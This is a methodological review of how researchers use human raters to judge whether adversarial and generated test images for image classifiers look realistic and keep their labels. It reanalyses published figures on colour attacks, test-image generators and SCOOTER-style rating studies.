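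When images are shown for less time, workers guess more, both when choosing the more realistic image of a pair and when labeling a single image. If the images flash by too fast to see, workers will pick the altered version about half the time, which is a perfect realism score. Under the same conditions, workers labeling an image from ten classes would pick the intended label only about 10% of the time. Shortening the exposure can therefore make an attack look more realistic, but it would also make workers choose the intended label less often.

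The two-second limit probably affects only the realism score. Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need about 150 milliseconds of attention to make sense of an image, so most workers could name a clear object well within two seconds. If Xiao and colleagues had also asked what each picture showed, the limit would probably have made little difference to the answers. But two seconds may be too short to compare the curve of a handlebar in two photographs.

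### Rotations and shifts

Some attacks move the whole image instead of bending parts of it. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that small rotations and shifts alone could make classifiers much less accurate. That conclusion assumes the original label is still correct for the moved image. Engstrom and colleagues write that the transformations "appear natural to a human", but their introduction presents this as a premise, not as the finding of a labeling study.

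The assumption that moving an image preserves its label is reasonable for small movements of ordinary photographs. Cameras are often slightly tilted and objects off centre, and a bicycle leaning a few degrees is still a bicycle. The assumption is less safe for digits such as 6 and 9, because a large enough rotation turns one into the other.

A paired realism test would be a poor way to check the labels of rotated images. A rotated photograph can have empty black corners, which workers would notice beside the original, so the attack could score close to zero even if everyone recognised the object. A more useful test would show workers single images rotated by increasing amounts, ask what each one shows, and find the angle at which their answers begin to change.

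## Recoloured images: average realism scores and the question of class

Recolouring a photograph leaves every outline in place, so the result can pass for an ordinary photograph, whereas rotating one can leave black corners that expose the edit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) tested a colour attack, cAdv, and a texture attack, tAdv, with the same kind of paired realism judgment that Xiao and colleagues had used. The colour attack removes a photograph's colours and uses a colorization program to add new ones that mislead the classifier. The texture attack blends in the texture of another image.

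Bhattad and colleagues used 200 altered images for each attack. Mechanical Turk workers saw an altered image and an unaltered one for three seconds, then chose the one that looked more realistic. At least ten workers judged each pair, and 598 workers took part. The researchers excluded workers who finished too fast, although random clicks would have raised the attacks' scores. On average, workers chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for cAdv and 43.3% for tAdv.

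### Scores by setting and by class

Each of those averages comes from one setting of its attack, cAdv8 for the first and a tAdv setting marked 250/1 for the second, so neither describes everything the attack can produce. Bhattad and colleagues also report separate scores for object classes under another setting, cAdv4. The last column of the table gives the minimum share of viewers who noticed a difference, whichever image they preferred, according to the guessing model from the stAdv study.

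| Setting | Images | Altered image preferred | Smallest share who noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv8 | All | 0.476 | 5 |
| tAdv, 250/1 | All | 0.433 | 13 |
| cAdv4 | Photocopiers | 0.30 | 40 |
| cAdv4 | Mergansers (diving ducks) | 0.65 | 30 |

Each average comes from about 2,000 votes, ten on each of 200 images. If the votes were independent, random guessing would produce a score at least as far from 0.5 as cAdv8's about 3% of the time. The texture attack's score is six standard errors below 0.5, so workers noticed some of those changes.

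It is unclear how the study had 600 different pairs per attack, since 200 altered images can make only 200 pairs with their own originals. Three settings for each attack would explain the number. Bhattad and colleagues also list scores for BIM and CW, two standard attacks that make small changes to pixels, but the two scores are swapped between one table and another, so readers can't tell which attack's images looked more realistic.

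### What the average hides

As with stAdv, an average close to 0.5 can hide a few obvious failures. If workers can't tell the images apart in 188 of 200 pairs, but the new colours in the other 12 are absurd and everyone picks the original, the average is

(188 × 0.5 + 12 × 0) ÷ 200 = 0.47.

The share of failures can be larger still if workers sometimes prefer the altered image, as they did with the mergansers. For example, if 150 pairs score 0.5, 30 score 0 and 20 score 1, the average is 0.475, even though every worker identifies the altered image in 15% of the pairs.

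The class scores suggest that something like this happened. Photocopiers scored 0.30 and mergansers 0.65. These scores also average 0.475, almost exactly the score for cAdv8, but neither is close to 0.5. If Bhattad and colleagues divided the images evenly among their ten classes, each class score is based on about 200 votes, and chance is very unlikely to explain why either one is so far from 0.5.

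An attacker who can pick the best images would avoid photocopiers, but one who has to alter a whole collection without being noticed needs a low failure rate on the worst images, which a score averaged over all images doesn't measure.

### What ten votes say about one image

Ten votes are too few to judge how realistic most individual images look. If nobody can tell a recoloured photograph from its original, the number of "real" votes it gets is distributed like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. It will get two or fewer 5.5% of the time. Among 200 such images, about 11 would score 0.2 or lower by chance, so a researcher would be wrong to treat those low scores as evidence that the attack had failed on those images.

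An image can also look perfectly realistic by chance. If its true score is 0.3, meaning at least 40% of viewers can tell it apart from the original, it will still get five or more of its ten votes about 15% of the time. An image with exactly five votes could have a true score anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.81. Estimating the true score to within 0.1 would take about 96 votes.

A score of zero is good evidence that something looks wrong, because an image that viewers can't distinguish from its original gets no votes only once in 1,024 cases. But in a set of 200 such images, the chance that at least one gets no votes by luck is about 18%.

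As with stAdv, the votes are more useful for describing the whole set. In the example with 12 absurd recolourings, at least 12 images would get no votes, whereas the expected number would be 0.35 if every image had the same true score of 0.47.

### When colour is part of the class

Recolouring an object can change its apparent class. A blue car turned red is still a car, but a lemon turned green may pass for a lime, and changing a duck's breast from white to red may make it look like a different species. A paired realism test can't detect such changes, and a colorization program may make them harder to spot because it is designed to choose plausible colours.

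The two classes with known scores illustrate this. Workers usually preferred the real photocopiers to the recoloured ones, but people would probably still recognise a pink photocopier as a photocopier. Workers usually preferred the recoloured mergansers to the real ones, yet the only merganser among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is the *red-breasted* merganser. A worker who isn't a birdwatcher could find a white-breasted one convincing, although it might be closer to a common merganser. The photocopiers' label is therefore safer, despite their lower realism score. The recoloured mergansers may all have kept their class, but their score of 0.65 is not evidence of this, because Bhattad and colleagues did not ask workers what the images showed.

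Whether a new colour changes the label also depends on the list of classes. ImageNet has one class for traffic lights, so a red light turned green keeps its label. For a driving system that sorts signals into "stop" and "go", the same edit changes the correct answer from "stop" to "go". ImageNet has a class for lemons but none for limes, so workers who had to choose from its labels might call a green lemon a lemon because nothing else fits.

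An attack's apparent successes can also include a disproportionate share of images whose true class has changed, because a classifier should react to colour most strongly where colour helps to define the class. Suppose that an attack recolours 1,000 photographs, and colour helps to define the class in 100 of them. The classifier changes its answer on 10% of the other 900 and on half of the 100, which makes 140 apparent successes. If the new colour changed the true class in 40 of these, the validity rate is 71%, even though the class changed in only 40 of the 1,000 photographs.

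Asking five workers to name the class of each of 200 recoloured images would have required only 1,000 answers, half the number behind one average realism score. Any answer list should include the classes that the new colour might suggest.

### Naming objects in grey and false colour

Laboratory studies give some idea of which labels still apply after an image is recoloured. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a noise pattern. Participants then chose one of 16 classes, guessing if they were unsure. One experiment showed some of the photographs in grey. Another reversed the colours of some images but kept their brightness, so that reddish objects turned greenish. The researchers describe both changes as comparatively minor, and people and classifiers handled them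 about equally well.

In an earlier version of the work, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues' *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), accuracy fell by an average of 1.88% on the grey images, which was not statistically significant. Only three people took part, one of them an author, and they differed in how well they managed without colour. The reversed-colour experiment had six participants. These groups are small, but each person judged more than 1,000 images. Longer viewing would probably have made the task easier.

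A stronger change of colour has a larger effect. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), 63 people tried to recognise images covered by a primary colour. Their median accuracy was 80.95%, compared with 85.71% for the control images. These medians are consistent with 17 and 18 correct answers out of 21, so the typical participant may have missed just one more recoloured image than control image. For three classifiers, the median fell from 76.19% to 38.10%.

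Geirhos and colleagues deliberately used 16 everyday classes in their experiments: aeroplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven and truck. People can tell all of these apart by shape. The researchers merged more than a hundred of ImageNet's dog breeds into one class, and a participant who saw a greenish merganser only had to click on "bird". The results are good evidence that recolouring preserves labels for broad classes like these, but they don't cover species of duck, varieties of apple or the state of a traffic light.

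Grey images could still help to sort a finer list of classes. If people can name the exact class from a grey photograph, its shape is probably sufficient, but a grey lemon that half of them call a lime needs a closer check. The test is incomplete because removing the colour doesn't show whether a false colour can suggest another class.

### Brightness as a substitute for people

The authors of several other colour attacks did not run a labeling study. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, began with the right condition. With F for the classifier and Ω for human vision, they looked for an image x* such that

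Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x).

They then replaced the first part with x*ᵥ = xᵥ, which requires only that every pixel's brightness value stay the same. The attack tries up to 1,000 random combinations of hue and saturation and reduced one classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%.

Hosseini and Poovendran justify the replacement by "shape bias", the finding that people rely mainly on shape when they name things. Their introduction describes this as a preference for shape over size or texture. Later, they cite the same source for a preference for shape over colour, which is the claim the attack depends on. Otherwise, they relied on their own judgment that the objects in the pictures remained recognizable.

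That view is reasonable for CIFAR-10, the dataset they attacked, which has ten broad classes such as bird, frog and truck. But the images are only 32 pixels wide, so shapes can be unclear, and colour may help people identify the object more than it would in a large photograph. Some blurred animals might look more like frogs when recoloured green. Having people vote on the class of a few hundred images would have settled the question.

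### Natural colours and automatic quality scores

In *ColorFool*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) thought that the hue-and-saturation attack often produced unnatural colours. Their attack automatically divides each photograph into regions. It leaves the colours of people unchanged, keeps plants, water and sky within natural colour ranges, and lets everything else take any colour. The natural ranges are based partly on colours that people had recommended for grey pictures.

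These rules protect the regions where a viewer would notice a strange colour, but those may not be the regions that determine the class. A bird or a bowl of fruit is outside the protected categories, so the attack can give it any colour. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked three photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which differ partly by colour.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues judged the recoloured images with NIMA, a program trained to predict how people would rate a photograph's quality. In attacks on one classifier, ColorFool's ImageNet pictures scored 5.24 and the originals 5.23. But NIMA doesn't reliably give strange colours lower scores. On a collection of scenes, pictures from the hue-and-saturation attack scored 5.05, slightly above the originals' 5.02, although the researchers considered their colours unrealistic. The score also doesn't measure whether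 a picture's label is still correct.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, criticised ColorFool for relying on its designers' intuition about which regions are sensitive. They built a library of colours from real photographs, with 20 sets of colours for each of 150 kinds of object or surface. The attack picks a set for each region, blends the sets according to the size of the regions and applies one colour transformation to the whole picture. Because the sets are blended, an object may end up with a colour that real examples of it don't have. The library also can't provide separate colours for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, because it covers only 150 kinds of region.

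Yuan and colleagues also relied on NIMA and on example pictures. Their images scored 4.939 for technical quality, compared with 5.033 for the originals. The lowest score of the six attacks they compared, 4.718, went to cAdv, the attack whose images Bhattad and colleagues' workers had accepted almost half the time. The two studies may have used different settings, but the result gives little reason to treat NIMA as a substitute for viewers. (Fazlija and colleagues, whose participants later noticed the changes made by three colour attacks, warn that automatic metrics predict human perception poorly.)

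An appendix to *Natural Color Fool* discusses how one step of the attack affects human perception. It shows pictures made with and without the step and gives the researchers' judgment that they look the same, but it includes no experiment with viewers. The paper also shows a recoloured great egret. Yuan and colleagues observe that some defenses meant to remove the attack damage features that identify the bird, such as its feathers. White plumage also helps identify a great egret, but they did not ask anyone whether the recoloured bird was still one.

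## Generated test images: asking people to confirm a stated label

Researchers developed several colour attacks without asking anyone what the images showed. Software testers, who generate images to find a classifier's faults before its users do, have more often asked people about an image's class. In several recent studies, they told people the intended label and asked only whether the image fitted it. People find this task, label confirmation, easier than naming the object themselves.

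### When a failed test counts

Testers, like attack designers, usually take an image whose label they know, change it until the classifier's answer changes, and assume that the original label still applies. If that label no longer applies, the classifier's new answer may be correct.

Ordinary programs can often reject bad input, such as a negative number given to a square root function, but an animal classifier will name an animal even when given a photograph of a car. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, describe this problem at SmartInside AI, a company whose software looks for faults in photographs of power lines and other equipment. To prepare for Canadian winters, the company adds artificial snow to photographs from South Korea. In one resulting image, the snow is so thick that even an expert could not find a fault, and in another,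 snowflakes appear where they make no sense. Testing on such images can produce errors that would never happen in use, and it takes time away from testing on realistic images.

Ghobari and colleagues call both pictures invalid, though thick snow hides the equipment in one and the misplaced flakes in the other only look wrong. Riccio and Tonella define "invalid" more narrowly in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They count an image as valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the classifier's list, however unrealistic it looks. A valid image can still have lost its original label, so they measured validity and label preservation separately.

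### Recognisable as the wrong thing

Riccio and Tonella compared five programs that generate test images. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, though DLFuzz makes smaller changes. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations (by Dunn and colleagues) change the numbers inside an image generator. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and bends the lines. Each program had to produce 100 misclassified handwritten digits and 100 misclassified house numbers, all starting from a 5. All but DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified ImageNet images, all starting from a pizza.

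The study recruited 220 Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 95%, and two workers judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or said that the image showed none. For pizzas, they chose between "pizza", the classifier's wrong answer, another real-world object and no real-world object. Each survey also included an image with an obvious answer, and the researchers accepted only workers who got it right.

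Riccio and Tonella dropped an image if only one of its two workers saw something recognisable in it. Their validity figure is the share of the remaining images in which both workers recognised something. Their label-preservation figure is the share of those valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza. The last column of the table uses the study's counts to give the share of all the images the program generated that were both valid and label-preserving.

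| Images | Program | Valid (%) | Label preserved, of valid images (%) | Label preserved, of all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 69 |
| | DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| | Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 56 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 50 |
| | DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 89 |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 77 | 79 | 41 |
| | DLFuzz | 96 | 50 | 35 |
| | Sinvad | 90 | 9 | 6 |
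| | Feature Perturbations | 81 | 46 | 28 |
| | DeepJanus | 61 | 9 | 4 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| | DLFuzz | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| | Sinvad | 60 | 83 | 25 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Sinvad's house numbers show that a generated image can be valid without keeping its label. Workers recognised a digit in 67 of the 74 images on which they agreed, but only about six of those digits were still a 5. For the other 61 or so, a classifier answer other than "5" may not have been an error. Across all five programs, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label, or about 23% of all the house numbers generated.

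The ImageNet rates come from 20 images per program and a single, easily recognised class. The digit rates also come from only one digit. Song and colleagues' results were much worse for the digit 1 than for any other, so a different starting digit could have changed the ranking.

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validity checkers. Both use a neural network trained to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, and reject any image that the network rebuilds badly. Their verdicts matched people's about 78% of the time. They accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, since an image that has changed from a 5 to a 1 still looks like a house number. They also rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, although workers could read 46 of the 76 on which the workers agreed with each other.

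The same gap affects attacks that use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, add a small push at each step:

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² s ∇ log p_f(yₐ | xₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ₋₁ is the unfinished picture, σₜ is the amount of noise at that step, s sets the strength of the push, and p_f(yₐ | xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen wrong class yₐ. The push changes the picture in the direction that raises this probability fastest. This can make the picture actually show the wrong class, which Dai and colleagues call a "flipped-label" image. They point out that an attack's success rate counts such images as successes. Their formal definition also counts them, because it compares the classifier's answer with the class given to the generator, whereas Song and colleagues' definition uses the human label.

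Dai and colleagues suggest that measures of image quality can reveal these failures, and they expect few from AdvDiff because it spreads its changes over many small steps. Quality measures should catch distorted images but are much less likely to catch a clean picture of the wrong class. Sinvad's readable but relabeled house numbers suggest that such pictures can be common. Small steps may well help, but only a vote on class can establish whether they preserve the label.

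### What happens to split votes

Dropping the images on which workers disagree can raise a validity rate a great deal. Suppose that each worker independently says that an image fits its label with probability p. With two workers, the reported rate is

p² ÷ [p² + (1 − p)²].

The numerator is the chance that both accept the image, and the second term in the denominator is the chance that both reject it. The formula leaves out split votes. With five workers and a rule that at least four must agree, the formula becomes A ÷ (A + B), where A = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) is the chance of at least four acceptances and B = (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ is the chance of at least four rejections. The table gives the results as percentages.

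| p | Two workers, splits dropped | Two workers, splits as failures | Four of five, splits dropped | Four of five, splits as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 69.2 | 36.0 | 79.5 | 33.7 |
| 0.7 | 84.5 | 49.0 | 94.5 | 52.8 |
| 0.8 | 94.1 | 64.0 | 99.1 | 73.7 |
| 0.9 | 98.8 | 81.0 | 99.9 | 91.9 |

When p is 0.7, 30% of answers reject the image, yet the four-of-five rule gives a validity rate of 94.5% because it drops 44% of the images. A stricter threshold normally lowers the validity rate, but it raises the rate if the study drops the images that miss the threshold.

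In Riccio and Tonella's study, workers disagreed on between 24% and 32% of each program's house-number images and on half of Sinvad's 20 ImageNet images. The reported rates of 60% and 83% for Sinvad's ImageNet images are based on ten and six images, respectively. Only five of the 20 were certain to be usable tests.

### 299 images out of 300

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher rate in *DILLEMA*. Their program captions a photograph, uses a language model to change a detail that should not affect the label, and then uses an image generator to redraw the picture from the new caption while keeping the original outlines. For example, a yellow bird on a twig might become blue.

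Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each image. The researchers required workers to have an approval rate above 95% and at least 50 completed tasks, and used control questions to filter out careless answers. They dropped any question on which fewer than four of the five agreed. In a random sample of 300 edited ImageNet photographs, workers reached agreement on every image and judged that 299 (99.7%) had kept their label.

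Baresi and colleagues write that workers had to "verify" that the edit preserved the relationship between image and label, which sounds like label confirmation. Asking workers to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes would also have been impractical. However, the paper does not give the question wording or say whether workers saw the original label.

The wording could matter even in the paper's own example. The paper gives the yellow bird's class as "bird", which would still be correct if the bird were blue. But ImageNet has no "bird" class. It has individual species, including the goldfinch, which is mostly yellow, and the indigo bunting, which is blue. A worker asked to confirm "bird" would accept an edit that turned a goldfinch into an indigo bunting, but a classifier that answered "indigo bunting" would be marked wrong.

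A second sample also casts doubt on the 99.7%. Baresi and colleagues had workers judge 100 edited images that ResNet18, a standard classifier, had got wrong, and 82.7% of these were valid. ResNet18 misclassified 53.29% of all the edited images. If 17.3% of its apparent mistakes were invalid, then at least

0.5329 × 0.173 = 9.2%

of all the edited images were invalid, and about 28 of the 300 in the random sample should have failed. Only one did, and chance cannot explain a difference that large.

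The likeliest explanation is that the two samples did not face the same test. The paper mentions two types of question, and says that the second sample was meant to show whether images were "valid and interpretable", which could be a higher bar than an unchanged label. Whatever the reason, 82.7% is the more relevant figure for a tester, who looks at failures. It may also be too high. No whole number of images out of 100 makes 82.7%, so the researchers probably dropped some. The largest set that fits is 81 valid images out of 98. (The figure could also be a share of individual answers.)

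Baresi and colleagues use the lower rate to correct their main result. Three classifiers failed on an average of 47.0% of the edited images, and the correction lowers this to 38.9%. It applies ResNet18's rate to the other two classifiers, which are more accurate. Their correction should probably be larger, since invalid images tend to make up a larger share of a more accurate classifier's apparent failures.

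### Pedestrians and the denominator

Baresi and colleagues also edited 100 computer-generated street scenes, changing the weather or the light, and asked workers whether the roads, vehicles and pedestrians were still there. The table shows the reported rates alongside the rates we get if we count questions without a consensus as failures.

| Object | Questions | No consensus | Reported rate (%) | Rate with no consensus as failure (%) |
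|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 100 | 7 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Vehicle | 25 | 1 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Pedestrian | 15 | 2 | 84.6 | 73.3 |

The reported 84.6% must be 11 of the 13 pedestrian questions that reached a consensus. Out of all 15 pedestrian questions, the rate is 73.3%. Neither figure is precise, and with 13 cases the result is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 98%.

If two or three of the five workers cannot find a pedestrian in a still image, the image is a poor test of whether driving software should have found one, even though a split vote does not prove that the pedestrian had disappeared. Counting such images as failures is the safer choice here, and a study that reports both figures lets readers choose.

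The choice affects what the tests show about the software. Baresi and colleagues found 34% more misclassifications of pedestrians in the edited scenes than in the originals, and concluded that the software needed further training on pedestrians. But if the edits had removed pedestrians from a fifth of the scenes that contained any, some of these errors would be places where the software correctly found nobody.

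### Why confirming is easier than naming

When people choose from a list, the number of labels limits how much guessing can help. A yes-or-no question has no such limit. Suppose that a share k of people recognise the object, and the others say yes with probability b. The share of yes answers is then

H = k + (1 − k)b.

If 60% of people recognize the object (k) and 70% of the rest say yes anyway (b), 88% confirm the label. If the people who didn't recognize it had to guess from a list of twelve labels instead, only 63% would choose that label. A high b is plausible because the question suggests an answer. Someone who would never have thought of a shark may see one in a grey smear after reading "shark". A majority vote among three workers makes the problem worse, raising the rate from 88% to 96%, because it hides most of the remaining "no" answers.

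A researcher can measure b by sometimes asking about a false label. If F is the share of people who accept the false label, then F is an estimate of b, and

k = (H − F) ÷ (1 − F).

In the example, 88% accept the true label and 70% accept a false one, so k is 60%. None of the confirmation studies described here reports checking how often people accept a false label. The false label has to be plausible, as with the answer lists in Dujmović and colleagues' experiment, because people are likely to reject an obviously wrong one, such as "bus" for an image of a pizza.

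The classifier's answer is a good choice for the false label, because workers' responses then also show whether that answer was wrong. Many photographs have more than one correct label. A picture of a dog with a tennis ball fits both "dog" and "tennis ball", so confirming that it contains a dog does not show that a classifier was wrong to answer "tennis ball". The classifier has clearly failed only if people accept the intended label and reject the classifier's. Riccio and Tonella's pizza question came close to testing this, since workers had to choose between the two labels, but they could not say that both were right.

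Asking people to confirm a label has an advantage when they don't know the object's name. Few people would volunteer "electric ray" for a picture of one, so a study that asked them to name it would count a good image as a failure. They could probably judge the picture well enough if they were told the name and shown an ordinary photograph for comparison.

### "Yes", "no" and "unsure"

In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) let people choose a third answer. Their method, HyNeA, adjusts a small network attached to a diffusion model until the generated image makes a classifier fail in a chosen way. They compared it with Mimicry, which uses an older type of generator to blend images, and GIFTbench, the search method that Maryam and colleagues used.

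Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether each image showed the stated class, and rated its realism from 1 to 5. Each survey had 22 test images and one attention check, and paid about two dollars. Twenty people gave usable answers, 11 to one set of images and nine to another. The label preservation scores were 0.787 for HyNeA, 0.463 for GIFTbench and 0.287 for Mimicry.

Weissl and colleagues define label preservation as the fraction of images that people judge to have kept their class, but their reported numbers don't fit that definition. GIFTbench supplied two images per survey and so received 40 answers. Its average of 0.463 corresponds to 18.5 yes answers, which suggests that an "unsure" counted as half a yes. With that rule, whole numbers of answers reproduce all three averages and their standard deviations.

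| Method | Images | Answers | Yes | Unsure | Reported score | Yes answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 200 | 155 | 5 | 0.787 | 0.775 |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 40 | 17 | 3 | 0.463 | 0.425 |
| Mimicry | 20 | 200 | 50 | 15 | 0.287 | 0.250 |

Giving half credit for "unsure" answers changes little here because few people were unsure, but the rule is generous. Weissl and colleagues say that many "unsure" answers may mean the images are nonsensical even to people, which is a reason to reject them.

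These scores are shares of yes answers, whereas most of the studies described so far took a vote on each image. The 155 yes answers for HyNeA could mean that a majority said yes to all 20 of its images, or to as few as 11. GIFTbench's score is based on four images of pizzas and teddy bears, the only two classes it supported, while the other methods also had to produce goldfish, poultry, and several sharks and rays.

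The confirmation problem is harder to dismiss because, in every HyNeA test on ImageNet, the classifier switched to the class it had originally ranked second, which for a tiger shark might well be another shark. Someone who can't tell a tiger shark from a great white could honestly say yes to either label. The annotators also didn't judge HyNeA's pictures before it altered them, so the 45 answers other than "yes" could reflect the alterations, the generator's own mistakes or the annotators' unfamiliarity with the fish.

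### Fleiss' kappa

Weissl and colleagues also report how far the annotators agreed, using Fleiss' kappa. This statistic compares the observed agreement with the agreement that people would reach by answering at random in the same overall proportions:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer for an image, averaged over all images. If eight of 11 people say yes and three say no, 31 of the 55 pairs agree, or 56%. Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

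The reported kappa was 0.336, which by a common convention is "fair" agreement. In the table, about 50% of the answers to the question about class were "yes", 44% "no" and 5% "unsure" over all three methods, so the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is about 0.45. If the kappa refers to this question, two annotators agreed on whether a named object was in the picture about 64% of the time.

The disagreement could come from careless annotators or unclear pictures, and kappa can't distinguish the two. Carelessness was a concern in a related survey on realism, where Weissl and colleagues used an attention check to filter it out and could use only 71.6% of the responses. Mimicry's images probably caused some of the disagreement too, since many had lost their structure.

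Kappa also depends on how many images are valid. If 97% of all answers in a study are "yes" and two annotators agree 95% of the time, chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942, and kappa is only 0.14. A study with excellent images can therefore have a lower kappa than one with mixed good and bad images, even though its annotators agree far more often. Reporting raw agreement alongside kappa avoids this confusion.

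### Pictures on the boundary between two classes

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) showed two assessors each image with its intended class and asked, "Is this image a valid example of this class?" The assessors answered yes or no without knowing which settings had produced the image. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, so the study has no split votes to drop, but it does not report how often they initially disagreed.

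The study varied a setting called truncation. The generator describes each picture by a list of numbers w, and truncation moves this list towards the average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ to 1 leaves the picture unchanged, and smaller values make it more typical. In the main procedure, the program then blended the picture with another class until the classifier changed its answer. The assessors judged 25 of the resulting pictures for each setting and dataset, including Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes.

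| Setting | MNIST (% accepted) | Fashion MNIST (% accepted) | CIFAR-10 (% accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 44 | 92 | 52 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 64 | 100 | 64 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 80 | 96 | 68 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 68 | 100 | 64 |

For handwritten digits, the assessors accepted 11 of 25 images without truncation and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. Two settings with the same true rate would differ this much about 2% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence for 0.6 in particular, because 0.6 was the best of several settings. The gap between 20 images at 0.6 and 17 at 0.5 could easily be chance. Some truncation probably helps, but 25 images per setting are too few to show how much is best.

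Label confirmation is hard to rely on for these pictures because the program looks for the point where the classifier switches from one class to another. A shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 may pass for either. Assessors who have just read "4" may accept it, and the study then records the classifier's answer of "9" as a fault. The near-perfect results for clothes fit this concern, since a shirt, a coat and a pullover can look much alike in a picture 28 pixels wide. Asking the same assessors about the classifier's answer would have shown how many pictures fitted both labels.

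Merabishvili and colleagues also divide the number of accepted images by the number of starting points, or seeds, that the program tried. By this measure, an adaptive setting, which lowered ψ only as far as each seed required, did much better on MNIST. It found 15 accepted failures in 161 seeds (9.3%), while ψ = 0.6 found 20 in 455 (4.4%). But the computer tries the seeds, and the adaptive setting made more work for the assessors for each accepted image. They accepted only 60% of its images, so they had to look at 1.67 for each one they accepted, compared with 1.25 at ψ = 0.6. Merabishvili and colleagues nevertheless say that the adaptive setting minimises human effort.

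### Asking people about fewer images

Ghobari and colleagues tried to save their reviewers' time more directly. Their program, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, such as differences in pixels, texture and the features that a neural network extracts. It learns from pairs that people have labeled valid or invalid, and labels a new pair itself only when its confidence is high enough. When none of the remaining pairs meets that threshold, a person labels a random batch of them, and the program learns from those labels and tries again.

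On photographs of power-grid equipment and a public collection, the program was right about 97.0% of the pairs on average, and 96.7% of the images it accepted were valid. That is good enough for many purposes, but invalid images would again make up a larger share of the images on which a classifier fails. A tester who can collect only a limited number of human labels would therefore do better to use them on the failures than on a random sample of all the generated images.

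## SCOOTER: rating single images with screened participants

Software testers mostly want to know whether a generated image still fits its label. Many attack papers also claim that people would not notice the change. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues released SCOOTER in 2025 to test that claim. It consists of a study plan, a website that shows the images, and scripts that analyse the answers. Participants see one image at a time, without the original, and rate how modified it looks. None of the six attacks in the main experiments passed the test.

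### From recruitment to rating

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for research studies, and used its filters to admit only people who said they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. Participants then took a colour-vision test in which they looked for digits in five pictures, one of which had none. The session ended for anyone who made a mistake.

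Those who passed read an explanation of what counts as a modified image, with examples such as filters, recolouring, noise and sharpened edges. They also learned that the photographs dated from the early 2000s and that real indoor pictures may have odd colours. They then took a comprehension test, in which they had to find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs of photographs. The researchers made these edits by hand in an online photo editor, so the test did not favour any one attack.

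In the main part, each participant rated 106 images in random order: 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 50 images from one attack and six attention checks. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants could go back to earlier images. In the first experiment, they averaged about six seconds per image.

Three of the six attention checks were photographs so heavily damaged that anyone looking at them should answer −2 or −1. The other three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. SCOOTER excluded anyone who failed two checks. Someone clicking at random would pass less than 1% of the time. All six checks came in the first three quarters of the images, so they could not detect a participant who stopped paying attention near the end.

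For the first experiment, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people. The colour test removed 17, the comprehension test 16 and the attention checks five. Another 16 left, did not consent or had technical problems. The remaining 74 rated the images.

*How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier prototype with a slider from −100 to +100 and a plan to invite 690 people for each of three attacks, enough for at least ten ratings of every image. The final version replaces the slider with five answer options and needs only 50 participants per attack, at a cost of about £215.

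### Are screened participants better detectors?

Screening removes careless people, but it also selects people who are good at spotting edits. Someone who picks the edited photograph 95% of the time will pass the comprehension test in 97% of attempts, while someone who is right 70% of the time will pass in only 42%. The colour test removes people who would probably miss many colour changes.

The explanation given to participants may matter more than how they were selected. They were told to rate unnatural colouring as modified and could earn a place on a leaderboard by rating images correctly, which gave them reasons to look for edits that an ordinary viewer doesn't have.

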